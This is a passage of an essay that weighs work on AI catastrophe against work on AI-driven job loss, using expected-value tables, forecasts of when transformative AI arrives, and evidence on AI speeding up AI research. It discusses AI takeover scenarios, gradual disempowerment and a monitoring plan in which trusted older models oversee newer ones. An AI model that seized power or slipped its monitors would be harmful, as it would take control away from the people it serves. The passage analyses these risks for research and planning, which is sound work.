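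It can also change which safety project looks best. A second project might add 0.4 points in the easy scenario, 0.9 in the contested one and 0.1 in the hopeless one. Someone who conditions on the contested scenario would reject it, because the original project adds a full point there. But its expected effect would be 0.49 points (0.20 + 0.27 + 0.02), about a third more than the original's. Training government officials to understand AI might be a project like this, since they could be useful however hard alignment proves to be.

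Weighting also preserves information about which scenarios are more likely. A campaigner for AI laws might have the most leverage if the public is moderately interested, and equally little if it is indifferent (no law will pass) or alarmed (a law will pass anyway). If indifference is four times as likely as alarm, a plan for an indifferent public deserves four times as much weight as one for an alarmed public.

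Labour policy has contested scenarios too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $1 billion spent on preparing for layoffs saves workers $1 billion if most would quickly find new jobs anyway, $20 billion if the outcome depends on policy, and $2 billion if the layoffs overwhelm any government. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected saving is $6.8 billion, and 88% of it comes from the contested scenario. A comparison between the two problems has to use the same measure for both, because comparing safety's effect in its contested scenario with labour policy's average effect would bias the result towards safety by a factor of almost three.

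### How this reasoning goes wrong

When Coral explains how unlikely the start-up is to succeed, Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because otherwise Amber can't win. Amber admits that she makes this kind of assumption whenever victory starts to look unlikely. Coral replies that a person could perhaps make one such assumption in a lifetime, but that making more is "sheer madness" because the improbabilities multiply.

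A campaigner might assume that alignment is only moderately hard, that company leaders will listen, and that China will sign a treaty. If each has an independent 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 2.7%. Two more such assumptions would lower it to about 0.2%. An economist can also end up planning for a similarly unlikely future by designing a basic income on the assumption that Congress will fund it, that AI profits will be easy to tax, and that landlords won't raise rents.

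Plans that assume an unlikely scenario can do harm if the assumption is false. Somebody who decides that humanity's only hope is an extreme law passed this year may, by pushing for it, discredit more modest laws that would have helped. This is less of a danger in a card game, where a player who has counted the outs correctly knows there are no other ways to win that the plan could spoil. People who each assume a different unlikely scenario may also undo each other's work.

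Another danger is sorting scenarios into the wrong groups. In the three-scenario example, the easy scenario would matter as much as the contested one if its leverage were 0.6 points instead of 0.1, a sixfold error. For the hopeless scenario, leverage would have to be 1.5 points instead of 0.05, a thirtyfold error. Misjudging the easy scenario is therefore more dangerous, because a smaller error is enough to change the priorities. It makes sense to spend some effort checking scenarios that look irrelevant, since one of them could turn out to be the best place to work. People may also tend to classify a scenario as contested because it calls for their own skills.

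People who concentrate on winning can also forget their other goals. Wizards of the Coast tells players never to concede, except to save time or to hide information before a later game. If a player would pay $200 to win and $10 to have the evening free, playing on is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 5%. A donor's money also has other uses, such as helping displaced workers, and the case for them gets stronger as the chance of preventing a catastrophe gets smaller. Conditioning hides this because it leaves that chance out of the calculation.

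### Preventing takeover or improving what follows

The chance of avoiding a takeover is only part of what effort can change. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future, and gives a formula for each:

value of reducing takeover risk = fall in the probability of takeover × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = rise in the value of the future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

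The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be if humans stayed in control, and it is small if that future would be miserable. Improving that future achieves nothing if a takeover happens anyway. Forethought uses the formulas to compare arrival dates for transformative AI, but they also help in choosing between safety and economic policy.

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. A safety programme would lower the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points. An economic programme would share the gains from AI more widely and raise the value of a future without takeover by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 100 (as good as it could realistically be). These figures are invented.

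| | Takeover unlikely, mediocre future | Takeover likely, good future |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding takeover | 95% | 40% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 30 | 80 |
| Value of the safety programme | 0.1% × 30 = 0.030 | 0.1% × 80 = 0.080 |
| Value of the economic programme | 0.05 × 95% = 0.048 | 0.05 × 40% = 0.020 |

The programmes have the same effects in both columns, but the economic programme ranks higher in the first and the safety programme ranks higher in the second. Economic policy is therefore most likely to outrank work on takeover when humans will probably stay in control but are likely to waste the opportunity.

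Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, suggests that improving the future we get if we survive may matter more than making survival more likely. It treats the expected value of the future as the probability of surviving this century multiplied by how good the future will be if we survive. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of survival is 80% and the future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising quality by one percentage point is then worth eight times as much as raising the probability of survival by one point. Removing 1% of the shortfall in quality (0.9 points) is worth 36 times as much as removing 1% of the risk (0.2 points).

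These ratios don't transfer directly to job loss. MacAskill and Trammell mostly consider problems such as the goals we give AI systems, the ownership of resources in space, and AI's effect on public reasoning. They also think work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. One reason is that a single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, whereas rules about space or the rights of AI systems need wide agreement. They expect this to be roughly offset because work on the future's quality is more neglected, but that would be harder to argue for unemployment, which governments already spend heavily on.

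On a very long view, most labour policy also gains little from the second formula, because its effects are unlikely to last for centuries, whereas the effects of the first laws on AI ownership might.

Someone who counts only people alive now can use the same formulas. Suppose layoffs will cost 30 million American workers a total of $4.5 trillion unless a takeover happens first, and a policy would halve that loss. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 95%, the policy is worth about $2.1 trillion. If a takeover would kill all 340 million Americans, lowering its probability by 0.06 percentage points would be worth about the same. A safety programme that cost as much as the policy but lowered the probability by less would rank below it.

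Some projects affect both the risk of extinction and the quality of the future, and can improve one while worsening the other. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought imagines a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would be authoritarian enough to make the future 5% less valuable. If survival without this government is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, the government would lower the future's expected value from 99 to 95, yet somebody who looked only at extinction risk would support it.

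Focusing only on catastrophe would be right if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, and nobody could bring about anything in between. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would eventually move close to the best possible one. If so, whether the future is good would depend largely on whether humanity survives. Forethought objects that a dictator with permanent control could create almost any kind of society, from terrible to excellent, and might not care which is morally best. This objection seems strong, and it gives people who care about the distant future a reason to work on who holds power after AI arrives, although not necessarily on jobs.

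### Which world gets saved

The formula for reducing takeover risk should use the value of the future that the work would save, which may differ from the value of an average future. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) makes this point about existential risks in general. Suppose we don't know whether humans are becoming more peaceful or will always have violent impulses. An asteroid strike is equally likely in either kind of world, so deflecting an asteroid saves an average world. A nuclear war is more likely in the violent kind, so preventing one disproportionately saves violent worlds, whose futures may be worse. If those futures were bad enough, preventing the war could do harm.

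*The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives an example with numbers. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| Illustrative case | Quality of the future | Risk of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 19% | 2% |
| Badly run world | 1% | 38% |
| Average | 10% | 20% |

If a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the chance that we live in the badly run world is 95% (38 ÷ 40). The expected quality of the future we saved is therefore only 1.9% (95% × 1% + 5% × 19%). Raising the chance of survival is worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the 10% average.

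The argument plausibly applies to AI takeover. A world that comes close to losing control of AI probably has reckless companies and weak governments, and may also share the gains from AI badly. But the size of the effect depends on how closely recklessness and a poor future go together, which nobody has measured. Higher risk could also go with a better future. MacAskill and Trammell mention that if very efficient algorithms are possible, AI may become dangerous more quickly, and the same computing power could produce more value in a good future. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save better worlds. They find this less convincing than the original argument, but admit that this is debatable.

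One reader of Trammell's post objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are poor evidence that people are violent. Trammell agreed that this could remove much of the difference between nuclear war and asteroids. Another reader doubted that one person's decision to start a war would reveal much about how humanity will behave in the long term, since behaviour varies between people and situations. This second objection is weaker for AI, because a near-takeover might reflect the failures of many companies and governments over several years.

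The argument also matters less to people who count only those alive today. A future that achieves 1% of what is possible over millions of years could still give today's 30-year-olds another 50 good years. Saving their lives would be worth nearly as much in a badly run world as in a well-run one, unless life became so bad that they would rather not live it.

### Planning for the worlds where humanity survives

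A person who expects catastrophe can still try to do some good in case it doesn't happen. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026) compares this to carrying an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of rain. The umbrella is useful if it rains, though it doesn't make rain less likely. The post's writer sold shares in AI companies partly for this reason, judging that if people are still around to spend the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares will probably have become worthless somehow.

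The writer adds that the overall chance of survival should determine how much to invest in later benefits. The same principle affects which economic policies are worth supporting. If a reform would be worth $100 billion to workers in twenty years, its expected value is $90 billion when the chance of extinction before then is 10%, but $10 billion when the chance is 90%. Unemployment benefits paid next year keep almost all of their value in both cases. Somebody who thinks extinction is likely has a reason to prefer immediate help for workers to slow reforms. If they also think that nothing can prevent extinction, they have a reason to put immediate help ahead of safety research.

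The futures in which humanity survives may also look unlike the one we currently expect. Suppose someone puts the chance of survival at 10%, with a 7% chance that governments stop AI development early and a 3% chance that companies build very powerful AI safely. A plan for coping with permanent mass unemployment would be useful mainly in the second case, so they should multiply its value by about 3%, not 10%. For someone who puts survival at 95% and expects AI development to continue, the same plan would be useful in most of the futures in which humanity survives.

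## Deciding which years to plan for

Scenarios differ in their dates as well as in how much effort can change them. Timelines are probability distributions over when transformative AI, or another stated milestone, arrives. (Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.)

People often justify putting catastrophe first by saying that transformative AI will come soon, which would leave little time to make it safe. A later date leaves more time for safety work, but it also gives weaker AI longer to displace workers and change politics. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that AI displaces a million American workers a year from January 2027 until transformative AI arrives. It will have displaced 2 million by the end of 2028, or 12 million by the end of 2038. In the second case, job loss could decide several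 elections before anybody has to worry about an AI takeover. (Whether unemployment will really come first is a separate question.)

Impact weighting applies to dates as it does to other scenarios, so planning only for the single most likely year would be a mistake.

### Why early arrival might deserve extra weight

*Timelines to what? A proposal* (2026), a post in the newsletter Multiplier, gives two arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for prioritising early dates. The first is that early scenarios are more neglected. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who influence it will be those already working on it, but if it arrives in 2038, world leaders and many others will probably have joined them. If the AI safety field grew tenfold by then, an additional worker might contribute only a tenth as much as one would today.

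The second argument is that early scenarios are easier to plan for. We probably know which companies and countries would build transformative AI in 2028, roughly what methods they would use, and which politicians would be in charge. A researcher who prepares for 2040 has to guess all of this, and might spend years working on safety for a kind of AI that nobody builds.

The risk of takeover is probably also higher if AI arrives early. Forethought expects that if companies automate AI research soon, AI will improve faster afterward than if they automate it later, which would give people less time to react. Faster progress would also weaken a common safety plan, in which developers use older models they trust to monitor newer ones, because the newer models would be much more capable. But today's models may be unusually safe, because they learn from human writing and so understand human values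 fairly well. A later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

Effort achieves most when success and failure are about equally likely, so higher risk doesn't always mean effort achieves more. If the early arrival of advanced AI made a takeover almost certain, extra work would do little to prevent it.

It also makes sense to do urgent work first, because nobody can go back and help with a date that has passed. Suppose 20 researchers think the end of 2030 and the end of 2040 are equally likely. If they split their time equally from January 2027, each date gets 40 researcher-years of work by the end of 2030, and the late date gets another 200 if 2030 passes without incident. Even if all 20 worked only on the early date until then, the late one would still get more work in total (200 researcher-years against 80). The exception is later work that has to start early. For example, a country that trains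 too few graduates for ten years can't make up the shortfall by hiring more teachers in the eleventh.

### Whether to spend two years on a master's degree

Multiplier turns the first two arguments into a calculation. It starts from when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future, rather than from when AI reaches a particular level of ability. Companies and governments have probably made some of these decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to cause human extinction and, if humanity survives, many more about how to use AI.

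For example, a person could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, up to the end of 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033 and nothing afterwards mattered, the two options would have the same total effect, because five years of work with the degree would achieve as much as seven years without it.

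The second column of the table below gives Greenblatt's rough view of when the important decisions will happen. The multipliers show how much more a given amount of work achieves in each period than in 2029 to 2036.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
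| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Total | 100% | | 103.3 | 100% |

Without the multipliers, starting work immediately scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20). Taking the degree scores 63, because the student misses the first period but does 1.4 times as much in the next two (1.4 × 45). The years after 2036 are left out because the degree no longer makes a difference by then. With the multipliers, starting immediately scores 90 and the degree still scores 63, so starting immediately becomes the better choice. Multiplier compares starting immediately to arriving at a fire straight away with a weaker hose.

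The result rests heavily on the multiplier for the years before 2029:

| Multiplier before 2029 | Start work now | Take the degree | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 63 | Degree, by 20% |
| 1 | 60 | 63 | Degree, by 5% |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 | Neither |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | Work, by 19% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | Work, by 43% |

Nobody has measured this multiplier. Multiplier adapted its figures of 3 and 1/3 from a 2024 internal survey, apparently at Coefficient Giving, that asked a slightly different question. It says the figures may be "totally wrong". But the tie comes at a multiplier of only 1.2, so anyone who finds the argument from neglectedness even mildly convincing has a reason to start work now.

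The 40% is just as uncertain. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the person's yearly effect to break even. A few degrees might do that by opening jobs that are otherwise closed. Part-time work would also help, since a student who did half a normal year's work in each year of the course would score 85.5, almost as much as someone who skipped the course.

The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect this choice, but it matters for investments that last longer. If the degree's benefit never wore off, the degree would be the better choice as long as the early multiplier was below about 1.6. If work after 2036 also counted in full, that threshold would rise to about 2.3.

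The answer may be different for someone who wants to work on job loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shares of decision importance for labour policy are 5%, 25%, 40% and 30%, because governments will make few big decisions about mass unemployment before they see any. Starting work now then scores 70 and the degree scores 91, and the early multiplier would have to exceed 5.2 for starting now to score higher. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore reasonably make opposite choices, one taking a job in AI safety now and the other studying labour economics first.

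### What the future is worth on each date

The multipliers cover how much a person's work can change, but not how much a success would be worth. That could also vary with the date, because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. Forethought compares three scenarios, defined by when AI companies fully automate their own research:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies gets there first. The world looks much as it does now, with limited use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements.
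- By the end of 2035, the leader is probably still American but could well be Chinese. Governments and businesses have had about ten years to get used to AI like today's.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are equally likely to lead, and AI improves more slowly after the automation.

Two of its researchers separately estimated the chance of a near-best future in each scenario, assuming no AI takeover. Each multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well. Each cell below gives one researcher's figure before the slash and the other's after it.

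| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
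| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

(Forethought gives 14% and 4.3% for 2045, but its own figures multiply to the numbers here.)

The two researchers' estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of four or five, but both are highest for the middle date, 2035, at about 30% to 50% above 2027. The first row covers extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. For 2027, one researcher gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. The same researcher gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% risk that a few people then take control. The total risk is 23.7% (0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%). For 2035, the estimated risk of an American coup falls to 10%, because institutions have had more time to prepare, but China's chance of leading rises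 to 30%, so the total falls only to 20.5%. For 2045, China's chance of leading is 50%, which accounts for nearly all the risk.

A person should therefore focus on 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by about 30% to 50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks that researchers and policy experts who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because a shortage of skilled people would limit what money could buy in a year. In the later scenario, funders would have time to build organisations and train staff, and they might also be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers that humans can control. Their savings would also have longer to grow. The effective altruism community, to which many people in AI safety belong, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources two to six times over eight more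 years.

In this illustration the value of the future is 1 in 2027 and 1.4 in 2035, and the risk reductions are invented:

| | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's reduction in takeover risk | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Researcher's leverage | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Funder's reduction in takeover risk | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Funder's leverage | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The researcher has more leverage in 2027 and the funder has more in 2035. But Forethought leaves out how likely each date is. If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, the researcher's expected impact would be 2 for 2027 and 2.8 for 2035, so the researcher should lean towards 2035 as well.

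A funder who plans for 2035 can spend the money before then. Some work that would help in 2035, such as training researchers or supporting junior politicians who might reach high office, has to start years earlier.

The case for planning for later dates is even stronger for work that would improve a future without a takeover, and Forethought tentatively suggests 2045. Such work is wasted if a takeover happens, and a takeover is probably less likely at later dates. People who want the first laws on AI ownership to be fair therefore have more reason to prepare for the 2040s than people who work on alignment do. But people seeking fair laws may have less influence by then, especially if governments or Chinese companies run the leading projects.

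Forethought calls this a rough note and says it could easily have ranked 2027 highest if it had made the estimates on a different day. The researchers had expected later dates to look better until they considered China. Someone who counts only people alive today can largely ignore the 30% to 50% adjustment and favour whichever date allows the larger reduction in risk.

### Work that takes years to pay off

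The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should hold either short or long timelines. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The experts are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting early arrival, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving within about a year and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years.

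Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he puts the chance of arrival within five years at 20%. Such a wide range does not entitle a minister to pick whichever date is convenient. Ord compares doing so to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty would be no better, because certainty will probably come too late for anything except hurried measures.

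Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. A new research field, a PhD or a career in government may achieve little in three years but a great deal in fifteen. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, where hundreds of people now work.

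It takes about five years to plan and publish a book and for it to influence people. Ord once thought there was no longer time to write another one. But if transformative AI has only a one in five chance of coming first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Losing the other 20% matters little when choosing what to work on, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

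Ord accepts that the greater neglect of AI safety today gives direct work an extra multiplier, which is sometimes a larger effect than the risk of finishing too late. We can put the two together. Suppose direct work achieves 1 unit if transformative AI arrives after the slow project would have paid off, and L units if it arrives earlier, while the slow project achieves nothing if it is late. If p is the chance of early arrival, the slow project breaks even when:

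value of the slow project if it is in time = 1 + L × p ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance that AI arrives first | Break-even value with L = 1 | Break-even value with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 3 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival and Multiplier's factor of 3, a book needs to achieve only 1.75 times as much as direct work would in the same world. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. The table suggests this guess is reasonable if early arrival is fairly unlikely, but not if its chance is well above half.

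Broad timelines also strengthen the case for labour policy. On Ord's estimates, a reform of income support that takes five years to pass would keep most of its value. Ord thinks that if transformative AI comes as late as 2035, unemployment may already have reached double figures, and public feeling about AI could be very strong. Laws that no legislature would consider today might then pass easily, but somebody would need to have drafted them. A plan that relies on the current president or today's leading companies might be useless by then.

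### How fast AI is progressing now

Ord wrote before November 2026, when much new evidence came out, most of it about how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to investigate this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it.

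Kokotajlo's group of forecasters reacted strongly in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

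This milestone differs from Ord's, since AI could become able to do most office work before it changes civilisation. But if the forecasters are even roughly right, a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years looks too low, and so does Greenblatt's 15% for the years before 2029. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Moving three points of decision importance from after 2036 to before 2029 would make the master's degree tie with immediate work, without any leverage multiplier.

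However, the evidence behind the new forecasts has a large gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

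Separate tests also show rapid progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues of METR estimate that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. Public models now manage tasks that would take a skilled human up to 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that would shift any forecast date by only about four months.

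A more serious doubt is whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on tests, it would be only about a year behind. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is improving much more slowly, so the gap widens every month.

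AI also still does badly at some work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This affects estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher could arrive, because it would have to choose good research questions as well as write code.

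The November evidence justifies giving 2027 and 2028 more weight than most people did in the summer, but it doesn't justify ignoring later years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if AI takes longer. A funder could meet this standard by paying for security work at AI companies now and training officials who will be useful in 2035. One person has less room to do both, but could start a policy job now and study later if AI takes longer.

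The forecasts may also change again before a two-year course is over. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A student who enrolled that summer because of the 2030 date would have lost most of their reason for enrolling within three months.

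## Checking whether the two problems are separate

Catastrophe and job loss from AI may not be separate problems, although anyone who divides a budget between them assumes they are. Job loss could help cause a catastrophe, which would make some labour policy safety work too. The same AI systems could also cause both, in which case work on those systems helps with both.

### Whether mass unemployment would come first

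In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, challenges the common view that mass unemployment is the near-term danger and extinction the distant one. If AI replaced America's three million truck drivers, they would find other work, as people displaced by machines have done for centuries. To leave them unemployed for good, AI would have to beat them at nearly every other job they could do, including caring for people who want human company, intricate work with the hands, and interviewing neighbours for surveys. Some of these jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave more money to spend on them.

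AI that closed off all these options would have to do everything that, say, 10% of people can do. Karnofsky doubts that such AI would be far from AI that can do everything scientists and engineers do. He calls the latter PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) and thinks it could lead to explosive growth or even human extinction. PASTA might well come first, since research needs less motor control and social skill than many low-paid jobs. He suspects that people who expect a gap of decades assume that the same things are hard for AI as for humans.

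Events since 2021 mostly fit his argument. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, yet American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). In 2025, Amodei had predicted that it could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The kinds of jobs affected also fit his argument. The signs of harm are among young people in occupations exposed to AI, while the data centre boom has created manual work. Factories and construction firms both cut jobs in 2025 but have together added almost 200,000 in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

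The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about a million in a year. But the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell in November, so hidden unemployment probably isn't the explanation. A better reason for caution is that neither of Karnofsky's two kinds of AI exists yet, so nobody can say which will come first.

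His argument is also narrower than it may seem. He sets aside temporary displacement as normal job turnover, but the men laid off in weak labour markets lost the equivalent of 2.8 years of earnings. Serious economic harm could therefore still come early, even if permanent unemployability comes late. His argument does undermine waiting for mass unemployment before worrying about extinction, because that warning might come too late.

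### From lost wages to lost influence

Job loss might itself lead to an existential catastrophe, without any AI system plotting to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't function without human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI replaces the work, the process could go like this:

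1. Labour loses value. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI undercut firms that don't. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon match, which speeds up the change.
2. Workers have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
3. The state needs its citizens less. It can tax AI profits instead of wages, and it can replace soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines.
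4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and so make more profit.
5. People can no longer reverse the change. They might still be rich but have no say in where society is going, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

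An invented example shows why the third step matters. A government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages, and bad schools would lower wages by 10%, so neglecting the schools would cost it $8 billion a year. If AI profits replace most of this revenue and wage taxes bring in only $5 billion, the same neglect would cost $0.5 billion. If the government cared only about money, its incentive to fix the schools would be a sixteenth of what it was.

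The closest real cases are rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Their citizens tend to take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was strong before the oil money came. Norway's case supports the paper's main recommendation, to tax AI use before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

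One objection is that people would resist. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence may strike, organise or vote for restrictions while they still can. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

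Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI surveillance could make protest harder, and that countries that restrain AI may fall behind those that don't. But surveillance would matter most late in the process, and workers in today's democracies still have wages and votes. Jedlička therefore gives good reason to doubt that a slow, unopposed decline is the most likely outcome. He doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI could itself do great harm.

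Few people have put a probability on this kind of decline. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who believes there is an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control in a way that ends in extinction. Like other estimates of extinction risk, his estimate rests on personal judgement.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Job loss could also make society too fragile to survive some other shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

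Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario for 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. Fake evidence and mass surveillance have destroyed trust. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

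In this story, unemployment makes the consequences of the cyberattack worse, though it doesn't cause the attack. Even a small effect could be important. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of such an attack, and that the chance it kills everyone is 2% if there is mass unemployment and 1% if there isn't. Preventing mass unemployment would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. At $10 million per American life, that is worth $6.8 trillion, more than the $4.5 trillion that 30 million displaced workers lost in an earlier scenario.

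The weak point is the claim that society could not recover, since past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid-19 shows only that a shock can spread around the world, and the world recovered from it. The scenario is more convincing as a cause of many millions of deaths than of human extinction.

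The distinction does affect which institutions governments should build. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to that of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. An employment ministry that tracked job displacement could belong to this network, although few people would think of the ministry as working on existential risk.

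### A shared cause or a chain of causes

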